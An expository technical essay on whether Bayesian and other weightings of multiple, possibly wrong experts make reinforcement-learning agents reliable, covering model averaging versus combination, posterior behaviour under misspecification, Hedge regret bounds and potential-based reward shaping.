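# Whether combining experts makes reinforcement learning more reliable when some experts are wrong

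## What it means for an expert to be wrong and for an agent to be reliable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by acting, observing what follows and collecting a numerical reward. The agent isn't told which action is right, so it has to try actions to find out. Najar and Chetouani point out in *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) that this is slow and can be dangerous for a machine that moves in the world. Designers therefore often supply experts: existing controllers, human demonstrators, raters, or models trained earlier. "Expert" here means any source of advice the agent can use, whatever its quality. An agent with several experts can use Bayesian or other methods to learn a weight for each, which is that expert's share of influence. The question is whether such weighting makes the agent more reliable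 when some or all of the experts are wrong.

Suppose a robot arm that has to wipe a table has three controllers, which are programs that read the arm's sensors and choose its next movement. Two of them suit the arm, but an engineer tuned the third for a different machine, one whose joints give way on contact. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation*, measured how much such a mismatch can matter by running two learned wiping strategies on a robot and varying its stiffness. At low stiffness, pressing into the surface succeeded in 80 to 90% of trials and cautious tracing in 15 to 25%. At high stiffness, tracing succeeded in 75 to 85%, while pressing overloaded the arm. Converting the commands so that the new machine produces the same forces does not help much, because it preserves a movement that a competent operator would not choose on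 that machine.

The third controller may well have been the best of the three on its own machine. The owner of the new arm does not know which controller is unsuited to it, and the agent does not have this information either.

### The terms

At each step the agent is in a state (for the arm, its joint angles, the contact force and the part of the table still dirty). It takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The three controllers are policies, and so is what the agent learns. The return is the sum of rewards from a given point onward, usually discounted so that a reward *k* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*k*, with γ between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

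The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state *s* under policy π. A closely related quantity, Q^π(s,a), is the expected return when the agent first takes action *a* and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[V^π(s′)],

where R is the immediate reward and s′ the next state. Agents seldom know Q and have to estimate it; the learned estimate is the critic. A critic lets an agent compare the movements that three controllers propose without carrying out all three. It is also a second place for error, since the agent has little evidence about actions it has rarely tried.

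A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis it considers. It multiplies each probability by how well that hypothesis predicted the data, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. For the arm, the hypotheses might be that controller 1, controller 2 or controller 3 is the right one. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), write that the posterior captures the agent's full state of knowledge, but "subject to the chosen parametric representation". That condition matters here because, if none of the three controllers is right, the posterior still divides all the probability among them.

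### Where advice enters

Najar and Chetouani sort methods by the stage of learning that the advice affects: the reward, the value function, the policy or the final decision. They leave out demonstrations. The cases that follow need only four entry points, which differ in how easily the agent can discover a mistake.

An expert can give advice through the reward, by adding points for moves it approves of. The expert's errors then affect everything the agent learns from reward. In a well-known early case, an agent was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal, and a plausible bonus taught it to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

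When an expert advises on which action to take, it proposes a movement and the agent decides whether to carry it out. The expert does not change the reward, so the agent can recognize a bad proposal by its poor result, but only after using some of its experience to try it.

An expert can also be the imitation target, whose actions the agent learns to copy. Such an expert can be wrong because it uses information the agent lacks. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) trained policies to assign patients to physicians while further arrivals remained uncertain. Some of their experts were solvers given full information about the future. Policies trained on these experts did consistently worse than policies trained on solvers that planned under uncertainty, since the agent has no access to the future arrivals that justified the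 fully informed solvers' choices.

The last place an expert's error can enter is the feedback label. Raters score or compare the agent's behaviour, and the agent infers the reward from their answers. Errors are hardest to catch here because the agent often has no separate reward to check the raters against.

### Ways of being wrong

A noisy expert errs in no particular direction. Its mistakes tend to cancel over many consultations, or across many experts whose mistakes are independent.

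A constantly biased expert errs the same way every time, like a controller that always pushes two newtons too hard. Consulting it more often does not help, but an agent that works out the offset can subtract it. Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026) created such experts in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* by adding an offset, fixed for each run, to a controller's actions.

Other experts are good only in some states. One of the arm's controllers might work well in the middle of the table but fail at the edge. A single weight for that controller would be too low in the middle and too high at the edge, so the weight has to depend on the state.

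A stale expert, like the third controller, gave good advice in the past or would give it in a different setting. In *MULTIPOLAR*, Barekatain, Yonetani and Hamaya (2019) built 100 variants of each of six simulated tasks, with different link lengths, masses or friction, and trained a policy on each variant. A policy usually performed poorly when moved unchanged to another variant. Experts can also go stale while the agent is learning, as parts wear or the task changes. If an expert's weight is based on a long record of good advice, it will then fall slowly.

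Finally, an expert can consistently give the opposite of good advice. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) used an expert that rewarded every move away from the goal. Such an expert is as informative as a good one, provided the agent knows to reverse its advice.

That proviso distinguishes a wrong expert from a wrong model of the expert. Suppose a rater compares two wiping motions several times, independently, and prefers the worse motion nine times in ten. An agent that assumes the rater is right nine times in ten multiplies its odds by nine with every label. Starting from even odds, it reaches 729 to 1 in favour of the worse motion after three labels for that motion. With the same rater and the same three labels, an agent that correctly models the rater as wrong nine times in ten reaches 729 to 1 in favour of the better motion.

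Researchers often fix their models of experts in advance. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) models every teacher as Boltzmann-rational, so a teacher is more likely to prefer the better option when the difference in reward is larger. A parameter β, which the algorithm takes as known for each teacher, sets how strongly that difference affects the teacher's preference. If β is wrong, the agent gives the teacher's preferences too much or too little weight, and no positive β can describe a teacher who tends to prefer the worse option. Methods that don't model the teacher can also go wrong, because taking advice at face value amounts to assuming that it is right.

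### What the set of experts can offer

The quality of each expert is only half of the matter. What weighting can achieve depends on the set, and there are three situations.

When only one expert is good, the weights should concentrate on it, though the agent needs experience to find it. Fixed weights are a poor substitute. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) notes that a fixed mixture can be quite bad even if only one expert in it is bad.

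A combination of experts can be good even when no single expert is. Cheng and colleagues construct a case in which two experts have the same mediocre return, but an agent that switches between them at the right moments behaves optimally. A method that searches for the single best expert cannot find this policy, so it matters whether Bayesian weights give probability to single experts or to mixtures of them. It also matters how the experts are combined. Averaging a controller that pushes too hard with one that pushes too softly may produce the right force, but averaging one that steers left around a cup with one that steers right produces a path into the cup.

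There may also be neither a good expert nor a good blend of experts. *AC-Teach* (Kurenkov, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2019) calls a set of teachers insufficient when the agent cannot reach the goal by following one teacher's suggestion in each state, however it chooses among them. The agent then needs actions of its own, either as another candidate beside the experts' actions or as a correction to them. Barekatain and colleagues use a correction. They add the output of an auxiliary network to the weighted sum of the experts' actions, and train the network and the weights together.

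### Four tests of reliability

"Reliable" can mean several things, and the guarantees in this field cover different ones. The sections that follow apply four tests:

1. Given enough experience, the agent still reaches the optimal policy.
2. It learns no slower than it would have without experts.
3. It does at least as well as the best expert.
4. It avoids serious harm, both while it learns and after deployment.

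Test 1 sets no deadline. An agent can pass it after a million wasted attempts.

Test 2 checks for negative transfer, which occurs when advice makes learning worse. *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (2016) reports experiments with ten teachers in which a learner without advice outperformed learners with random teachers or the worst ones. An older method for learning from several teachers showed no learning when the teachers were very poor. An agent that ignores every expert passes test 2 automatically, so passing means little unless the agent also benefits from good advice.

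Test 3 has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form compares the agent's return over the whole task with that of the best single expert. The stronger form, which Cheng and colleagues use, requires the agent's value in every state to be at least the highest value any expert has there, V^π(s) ≥ max_k V^k(s), where *k* runs over the experts. Many theorems about learned weights concern regret, the agent's accumulated shortfall against a stated comparator. When the comparator is the best single expert in hindsight, low regret means that the agent passes the weaker form of test 3 on average over time. It guarantees nothing more, so an agent can have zero regret against three controllers that all break the table. For this reason, Berthelot and colleagues require a method to beat both the expert and a learner without experts wherever there is room to do so.

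Test 4 is different because a good average return can hide a rare disaster. One approach is to plan for the worst case. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) considers an agent whose reward function may be misspecified and uses a maxmin rule, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case return across the reward functions consistent with the experts' data. This protects against a misspecified reward as long as the true reward is among those considered. It does not by itself limit the damage a robot arm does while it is still learning how hard to press.

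A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, an agent that finds the best of three mediocre controllers and copies it exactly passes test 3 but fails test 1. Behboudian and colleagues examined a published method for turning arbitrary advice into extra reward, whose inventors had claimed that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They found an error in the argument, and in a grid of four cells the reversed expert kept the agent from settling on the optimal route. When they added the missing correction term, the agent found the route despite the bad advice. But when they replaced the reversed expert with a good one, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice, so the corrected method passed test 1 but failed test 2.

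Their own alternative uses the advice only to bias the choice of action, and fades that bias to zero. It reached the optimal policy with bad advice and learned faster with good advice. But they chose the fading speed to suit the expert, fading the bias over 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. An agent that cannot yet tell the two apart cannot make that choice.

Methods can also rank differently on tests 3 and 4. In one task from Berthelot and colleagues, a simulated aircraft has to fly a circle, and a crash ends the episode. Under clean conditions, the best method reached a return of 9,651, while a method that adds a limited correction to the expert's action reached 3,211. When the experimenters disturbed the aircraft at deployment, with an offset in the expert's actions or noise in the observations, only the lower-scoring method kept its return above zero.

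## What Bayesian weights do when no expert is right

A Bayesian agent can only shift probability among the arm's three controllers as it gets more data, even if all three are wrong. A simpler example with two forecasters and a coin shows the effect on the weights. One forecaster always gives heads a probability of 0.3 and the other always gives 0.6. The coin is fair, so both are wrong.

### Averaging and combining

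In Bayesian model averaging (BMA), a forecaster's weight is the probability that this forecaster alone describes the coin correctly. Write w_k for the weight of forecaster *k* and p_k(x) for the probability it gave to the outcome *x* that occurred. After each toss, the agent multiplies every weight by that probability and rescales:

w_k ← w_k · p_k(x) / Σ_j w_j · p_j(x).

Its forecast for the next toss is the weighted average of the two forecasts. With equal weights at the start, the agent gives heads 0.45. If the first toss comes up heads, the products are 0.15 and 0.30, so the weights become 1/3 and 2/3. These weights happen to give a forecast of exactly 0.5, which is correct. But the agent goes on multiplying, and after 50 heads and 50 tails the odds in favour of the 0.6 forecaster are

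(0.6 × 0.4)^50 / (0.3 × 0.7)^50 ≈ 794 to 1.

The forecast is now almost 0.6. The agent had the right blend after one toss and lost it as it gathered more data.

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, explained why this happens. Replying to a study in which BMA had performed worst among several ways of combining models, he argued that BMA is "soft model selection". It assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data, and it spreads the weight only while there are too few data to tell which one. In his example, a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of three overlapping circles, and each circle is a hypothesis. An equal vote among the circles classifies every point correctly. BMA moves the weight to the one circle that fits slightly better, so its accuracy falls as the training set grows. Even if one hypothesis has an error rate of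 20% and another 19.99%, BMA eventually gives all the weight to the one with 19.99%.

Minka's remedy keeps Bayes' rule and changes the hypotheses. In Bayesian model combination (BMC), each hypothesis is a blend, meaning a complete set of weights *w*. The agent keeps a probability π(w) for every blend it considers, and updates it by how well the blend forecast the outcome:

π(w) ← π(w) · Σ_k w_k · p_k(x), rescaled so that the probabilities of all blends sum to one.

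Suppose the agent considers four blends, which give the 0.6 forecaster a weight of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Their forecasts for heads are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the four start out equally probable, then after 50 heads and 50 tails the blend with weight 2/3, whose forecast is correct, has about 79% of the probability, and its two neighbours have about 10% each. Further tosses move more probability to the 2/3 blend.

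BMC works well only if some blend of the experts is accurate. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, no blend of 0.3 and 0.6 can exceed 0.6, so BMC settles on 0.6, as BMA does. The reward-shaping algorithm in the next section uses BMC and has the same limit.

### Where the posterior settles

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence determines which forecaster gains the weight. If P is the distribution that generates the data and Q is a forecast, the divergence is

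D(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. When the truth is P, forecasting with Q instead of P adds D(P‖Q) to the average log loss per toss. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

For the fair coin, the 0.3 forecaster has a divergence of about 0.087 nats and the 0.6 forecaster about 0.020. Each toss multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 forecaster by the ratio of the probabilities the two gave to the outcome, so the logarithm of the odds grows on average by the difference between the divergences, 0.067 per toss. After 100 tosses it is typically about 6.7, or odds of roughly 800 to 1. Chance can change these odds a good deal. In about one run in seven, there are 44 heads or fewer and the odds favour the 0.3 forecaster.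 After 1,000 tosses the typical odds are about 10^29 to 1, and chance seldom reverses them.

Such odds depend only on the difference between two divergences, so they can be extreme even when both forecasters are terrible. They don't show that the 0.6 forecaster is right. If the forecasters gave heads probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1, five heads and five tails would give odds of 62,000 to 1 in favour of the 0.1 forecaster.

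Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior in large samples ends up within a set of hypotheses that may have more than one member, and it need not converge to anything inside that set. For example, suppose the forecasters give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, which are equally far from the fair coin's 0.5. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 forecaster by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. In 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads or 100 tails is only one standard deviation, yet it produces odds above 10^17 to 1 in favour of one forecaster. The agent becomes almost certain of that forecaster by chance, and a later run of tosses can make it almost certain of the other.

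Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, gave conditions under which the posterior gathers around a single closest hypothesis, and showed how fast it does so. The observations must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, the prior must put enough probability near the closest hypothesis, and the set of hypotheses must not be too complex. The closest hypothesis can sometimes be good enough. In regression, which fits a curve to noisy data, their results imply that an agent can find the right curve even if it wrongly assumes that the noise has a normal distribution. But the conditions must be stronger when every hypothesis is wrong than when one is right. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, showed with examples that the posterior may not gather around the closest hypothesis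 even if the prior puts some probability arbitrarily close to it.

Reinforcement learning also breaks the condition of independent draws, because an agent's actions affect what it observes. Suppose a robot arm has two models of the table. Model A predicts well what happens when the arm presses hard, but planning with it leads the arm to press softly. Model B predicts soft pressing well, but planning with it leads the arm to press hard. An agent that trusts A will press softly and collect evidence for B. Once it trusts B, it will press hard and collect evidence for A. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) note that the actions of agents that learn with wrong models sometimes fail to converge.

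### Why the closest forecaster can be the worse guide to action

Suppose now that the agent can bet on each toss of the fair coin. The bet wins 0.45 on heads and loses 0.55 on tails. If heads has probability *p*, the average gain is

0.45p − 0.55(1 − p) = p − 0.55,

so the bet is worth taking only if *p* is above 0.55. The 0.6 forecaster expects to gain 0.05 a round and accepts. In fact it loses 0.05 a round on average. The 0.3 forecaster expects to lose 0.25, declines, and loses nothing. It is further from the truth by every usual measure, but its error doesn't matter here because 0.3 and 0.5 are both below 0.55.

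A BMA agent starts with a forecast of 0.45 and correctly declines the bet. Once the weight of the 0.6 forecaster passes 5/6, typically after about 25 tosses, the agent starts accepting and loses money from then on. It fails even the weaker form of test 3, because it does worse over the whole task than the best single expert. A BMC agent settles near 0.5 and declines. But its success depends on the set of forecasters. If they gave 0.6 and 0.9, every blend would be at least 0.6, and the BMC agent would also accept the losing bet.

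### Guarantees that hold against the best expert

Some guarantees hold even if every expert is wrong and the data follow no fixed distribution. The simplest concerns BMA and log loss. Suppose there are *N* experts with equal priors. The probability that the BMA mixture gives to a whole sequence of outcomes is the average of the probabilities that the experts give to it:

P(sequence) = (1/N) · Σ_k p_k(sequence) ≥ (1/N) · p_best(sequence).

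The inequality holds because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides shows that the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most ln N, or 0.69 nats with two forecasters, however long the sequence. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the 0.6 forecaster has a total log loss of 71.4 nats and the mixture 72.0. Forecasting the true probability, 0.5, would have given 69.3. With more tosses, the mixture's loss stays within 0.69 nats of the better forecaster's, but the gap between it and the loss from forecasting 0.5 keeps growing by about 0.02 nats per toss.

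The Hedge algorithm gives a similar guarantee for other kinds of loss that lie between 0 and 1. It gives expert *k* a weight proportional to exp(−η · L_k), where L_k is that expert's total loss so far and η is a learning rate. With log loss and η = 1, these are exactly the BMA weights for equal priors. The agent can follow one expert drawn at random according to the weights, or blend the experts' actions where the loss allows it.

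The bound follows from tracking W, the sum of these exponentials over all experts. W starts at *N*. After *T* rounds it is at least exp(−η · L_best), again because a sum is at least as large as each of its terms. In a round where the agent's expected loss is ℓ, a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, shows that ln W falls by at least ηℓ − η²/8. Adding up the rounds gives

L_agent ≤ L_best + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

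Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes the last two terms equal, and the regret is then at most √(T ln N / 2). For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 107, or roughly 0.01 per round.

The choice of loss makes a large difference in the betting example. If the loss is defined as 0.45 minus the winnings, it is 0 for a won bet, 1 for a lost bet and 0.45 for declining. The 0.3 forecaster has a loss of 0.45 a round and the 0.6 forecaster averages 0.5, so Hedge moves the weight to the 0.3 forecaster, while BMA moves it to the 0.6 forecaster. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound for two experts limits the Hedge agent's expected monetary loss to about 59, while the BMA agent typically loses about 500.

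Both guarantees, like any regret bound, are relative to the best expert, so they are weak if that expert is poor. Hedge in this form is also hard to apply in reinforcement learning because it requires the loss of every expert in every round, including those whose advice the agent did not follow. A robot arm that tries one controller's movement doesn't learn what the other two would have achieved. Each movement also changes the state for every later movement, so a controller's losses in the states the agent visited can differ from the losses it would have had if it had been in charge from the start.

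### When the posterior misses the closest hypothesis

In the coin example, BMA at least finds the forecaster closest to the truth. Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (2004; journal version 2007) proves that the posterior can fail to do this. The result concerns classifiers, which, like many experts in reinforcement learning, give an answer without a probability. To apply Bayes' rule, a designer has to turn those answers into forecasts, commonly by assuming that a classifier errs at the same rate on every input. A controller that works in the middle of the table and fails at the edge would violate this assumption.

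Their construction contains one good classifier and an endless list of bad ones. When the good classifier is wrong on 20% of inputs, about 72% of inputs are hard. Each bad classifier guesses at random on the hard inputs and is always right on the easy ones, so its error rate is 36%. After *m* examples, the agent can expect to find a bad classifier that has a perfect record by luck among the first 2^(0.72m) on the list. The prior falls roughly as one over the position on the list, so the lucky classifier has a prior probability of about 2^(−0.72m). The good classifier has a substantial prior, but because of its mistakes it gives the data a probability of only about 2^(−0.722m).

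In a large enough sample, the lucky classifier therefore has the higher posterior, but it is still wrong on 36% of new inputs. More data reveal its errors, but by then the agent can find another lucky classifier further down the list. The error rate therefore stays near 36% however much data the agent collects, although 20% was achievable. This gap of about 16 percentage points is the largest this construction can produce.

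Grünwald and Langford considered whether including every mixture of the hypotheses would help, as BMC does with experts. The posterior then converges again, but it may converge to a mixture that makes more classification errors than the best single classifier, because the mixture with the lowest log loss may not have the lowest error rate.

Grünwald and van Ommen, in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; shorter journal version 2017), found similar behaviour without an endless list, in an ordinary regression problem. In their main experiment, the outcome depended on four input variables plus noise, and the agent averaged over models with up to 50 or up to 100 variables. All the models assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, but about half the data points had no noise, with every input and the outcome equal to zero, and the rest had extra noise. A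 four-variable model was still the closest in KL divergence and the best for prediction. BMA nevertheless predicted badly and underestimated its own errors. When the noise really was the same everywhere, BMA performed very well.

BMA eventually recovered, but it needed much more data with 100 variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as a strong sign, though not a proof, that it would never recover with infinitely many variables. They concede that they chose the data to cause trouble, and that it is still unknown how often real data have this effect.

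An agent with three fixed controllers and one weight for each is unlikely to fail this way, because the posterior over a small finite set of hypotheses concentrates on the closest one unless there is a tie. The risk grows when the agent learns separate weights for every state, because it then considers a very large number of hypotheses and its experts are probably more reliable in some states than in others.

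### Slower learning and stacking

Grünwald and van Ommen trace the failure to the difference between log loss and squared error. A mixture of poor models can have a lower log loss than the best single model, so BMA keeps the poor models, even though the mixture predicts worse in squared error. Their repair is to make the agent learn more slowly. It raises each likelihood to a power η, usually below 1, before multiplying it by the prior:

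posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

This is again the Hedge formula, applied to log loss. Choosing η is difficult. A Bayesian would pick the value that gives the averaged forecast the lowest log loss, but that value tends to be close to 1 and does not solve the problem.

SafeBayes scores the hypotheses differently. For each candidate η, it goes through the data in order and computes the expected log loss on the next point for a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior. It then selects the η with the lowest total. An averaged forecast can have a low log loss even when the hypotheses behind it disagree widely. Scoring single hypotheses reveals this disagreement, which leads SafeBayes to select a smaller η. In one experiment with 100 data points, it chose about 0.4. In the misspecified experiments, SafeBayes needed about twice as much data to reach a given error as it did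 under a correct model, which is about as good as one could expect when half the points carry little information. With a correct model, it did slightly worse than BMA.

The theorem behind SafeBayes has strong conditions, including a fixed limit on the ratio between the probabilities that any two hypotheses give the same outcome. It covers the average of all the posteriors so far, not the latest one. Even where it applies, it guarantees only convergence to the hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence. For the fair coin that is still the 0.6 forecaster, who takes the losing bet. With a learning rate of η = 0.5, the odds in that forecaster's favor after 100 balanced tosses are 28 to 1 instead of 794 to 1, but they continue to rise. A lower learning rate delays the agent's commitment and can help a great deal when the posterior would otherwise miss the closest hypothesis, but it cannot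 add a better hypothesis to the set.

With stacking, the agent instead chooses the weights whose blend best predicts data that the individual models did not see during fitting. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) compares stacking with BMA, describing both as widely used methods for combining the predictions of several models. With equal numbers of heads and tails, stacking by log loss gives the 0.6 forecaster a weight of 2/3, as BMC does. But stacking is unstable when data are scarce because it selects a single blend, while BMC keeps a probability for each. After a single head, stacking would put all the weight on the 0.6 forecaster.

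Like any blend, stacking cannot get above 0.6 when the coin lands heads 80% of the time. If the agent scores the blends by log loss, it can also end up with one that does worse at the task than a single expert would, for the reason Grünwald and Langford gave. Scoring by the task's own loss avoids this mismatch, but the agent then needs to know what reward each blend would have earned, and a robot arm lacks that information.

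### When the agent assumes that the expert is optimal

The coin forecasters state their predictions openly, so the agent can compare them with the results. Sometimes an agent sees only the expert's outcomes, so it must assume something about how the expert behaves. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, using multi-armed bandits, which are tasks with a single state where the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. The agent sees the outcomes of an expert's actions, but not which actions the expert took. It learns by Thompson sampling, which means it draws one possible world at random from its posterior and takes the action that would be best in that world.

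They prove that seeing the expert's outcomes in advance gives a tighter bound on expected regret over *T* rounds:

C · √(T · (H(A\*) − I(A\*; D))).

Here *C* is a constant that depends on the task. H(A\*), the entropy of the best action A\*, measures how unsure the agent is at the start about which action is best. The mutual information I(A\*; D) is the average amount by which the expert's data D reduce that uncertainty. For example, if eight actions are equally likely to be best, the entropy is ln 8. If the expert's data always narrow the choice to two equally likely actions, the entropy drops to ln 2, and the bound falls by about 42%.

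The improvement depends on strong assumptions. The expert knows the true world and always takes the best action, and the agent knows this. The agent also knows what outcomes each action would produce in every possible world. The regret is an average over worlds drawn from the agent's own prior, so the theorem assumes realizability, meaning that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. The guarantees in a later section for imitating several demonstrators also assume this. The theorem covers only a single perfect expert, so it guarantees nothing when the expert is wrong.

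Even a perfect expert may not help. In one set of simulations, the best action had the same distribution of outcomes in every world and only its label differed, so the agent could not learn which action to take by watching the expert. In another set, with 500 possible worlds and 50 actions, the best action in the true world always produced one fixed outcome. There, an agent that could choose at each step between learning from the expert and learning from its own experience had 99% less regret after 500 steps than one that used only its own experience.

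Jarne Ornia and colleagues also examined what happens when the agent trusts a suboptimal expert. The posterior then concentrates on the worlds in which the best action would produce outcomes closest, in KL divergence, to those the expert shows. If the expert makes only occasional mistakes, the true world can remain the closest, and the agent still learns, but more slowly. An adversary who mixes in enough misleading outcomes can make a false world the closest. The agent then becomes "confidently wrong", and its regret grows in proportion to time.

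As a defence, they propose that the agent infer the expert's policy together with the state of the world. They tested this with 500 possible worlds, 20 actions and an expert who took the best action half the time and a random one otherwise. In worlds where a perfect expert would have been highly informative, the agent that trusted the expert had high and lasting regret. The agent that modelled the expert avoided this by learning to rely on its own experience instead of the expert, even though half of the expert's choices were optimal.

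This defence works only if the agent's assumptions about how the expert can be wrong are correct. The agent assumes that the expert follows a fixed policy and cannot fabricate outcomes. An expert who is still learning would violate the first assumption, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues leave that case to future work.

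## Bayesian combination of reward-shaping advice

In *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Experts* (2018), Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee proposed a way for an agent to use reward-shaping advice from several experts, some of them misleading. The agent learns a weight for each expert by Bayesian model combination (BMC) and adds their weighted advice to the reward in a form that cannot change which policy is best, whatever the weights are. The weights affect only how fast the agent learns, and they can be wrong in several ways.

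### Advice as a potential

Adding extra rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. In this method, each expert supplies a potential function Φ, which gives every state a score. For the wiping arm, the score might be minus the number of dirty patches left on the table. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives its normal reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1, cleaning one of five dirty patches raises the score from −5 to −4 and gives a bonus of 1. Making the patch dirty again gives a penalty of 1. An arm that repeatedly cleans and soils the same patch therefore gains nothing from the shaping, whereas a plain bonus for every cleaned patch would reward it each time.

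Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this form in 1999 and proved that it doesn't change which policies are optimal, a property called policy invariance. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) recounts that they also showed that no other way of adding to the reward has this property in every environment.

The proof is short. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂. Its shaped return is

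Σ_t γ^t · [r_t + γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)].

The first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second step subtracts the same amount. The second step adds γ²Φ(s₂), and the third subtracts it. Everything cancels except the starting potential, so

shaped return = ordinary return − Φ(s₀).

Taking expectations over what may follow an action *a* in state *s* gives

Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

The potential lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action without shaping is still the best with it, even if the potential is nonsense.

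### When the guarantee holds

The cancellation can fail when an episode (one attempt at the task) ends. If the agent stops in state s_N after *N* steps, no later step subtracts the last potential, so the shaped return contains an extra γ^N · Φ(s_N). *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, and ignoring the potential of the preceding state, which is the same for both, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent learns to prefer the state that gives no reward.

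Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, whether at a goal or in a state where a time limit interrupts the agent. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. The pseudocode of Gimelfarb and colleagues computes the shaping term the same way for every move, so anyone who implements the method has to add this step.

The guarantee also has to survive changes in the potential, because the agent revises its weights as it learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that it does, as long as each potential is recorded at the time of the visit:

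F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where *t* and *t*′ are the times at which the agent reached the two states. The number added on arrival is then the number subtracted on departure, so the sum cancels as before. The 2018 algorithm meets this condition by keeping the blended potential fixed during each episode. Gimelfarb and colleagues note that a version that updates after every step would need more care.

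Devlin and Kudenko tested their result on a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. In one version, every state the agent entered received a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the random potential lay between 0 and the state's distance to the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. Neither potential converged. In 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, the agents still learned the 41-step route, but more slowly than agents without shaping.

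### A potential is a starting guess

The delay is easiest to explain when the potential is fixed. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that use Q-learning, a standard method. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for every state and action and corrects it after each step. One agent receives shaping rewards, while the other instead starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s).

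Given the same experiences, both agents make the same corrections. The second agent's estimates are higher by Φ(s′) for the next state and by Φ(s) for the current state, and the shaping term accounts for both differences in the first agent's corrections. The agents' estimates therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most common rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates, so the agents behave identically under them.

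An expert's fixed potential is thus only an initial estimate of the values, which experience gradually replaces. A bad estimate can still slow learning considerably. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that when an agent has to find a goal, the time it takes to first reach it can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial estimates are too low, but grows only polynomially if they are too high and the environment is deterministic.

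Devlin and Kudenko also proved that the equivalence fails when the potential changes during learning. Suppose new weights raise the potential of one state by 10 and leave the others unchanged. The shaped value of every action in that state should then fall by 10. But if each update removes 40% of an estimate's error, the agent lowers only its estimate for the action it just tried, by 4. That estimate is then 4 points too low relative to the others until the agent has tried those actions too. Each revision of the weights can therefore disturb the agent's choices for a while, though not its final policy.

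Policy invariance passes test 1 because, given enough experience, the agent still reaches the optimal policy if its learning method would have reached it without advice. This condition matters for agents that store their estimates in a neural network, which often have no such guarantee even without advice. Invariance fails test 2 because a bad potential can slow learning without limit. Once the agent reaches the optimal policy, it does at least as well as every expert, but invariance doesn't limit how long that takes, so it gives no guarantee for test 3 while the agent is learning. It doesn't address test 4 at all, so a potential that makes hard pressing look attractive can lead the arm to break several tables before the agent learns otherwise.

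The guarantee does not depend on the Bayesian weights. A weighted average of potentials also assigns a score to each state, so it is itself a potential and the proof applies to it. Weights chosen at random before each episode would preserve the guarantee too. The reason to learn the weights is that doing so might speed up learning, which experiments have to test.

### How the algorithm learns the weights

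Gimelfarb and colleagues note that the ideal potential is the optimal value function V\*, the highest expected return achievable from each state, so they treat an expert's potential Φ_i(s) as a prediction of the return from state *s*. The algorithm assumes that if expert *i* is the right one, returns follow a normal distribution with mean Φ_i(s) and standard deviation σ. It estimates a single σ from the spread of all the returns seen so far, because keeping a separate one for every expert, state and action would be impractical.

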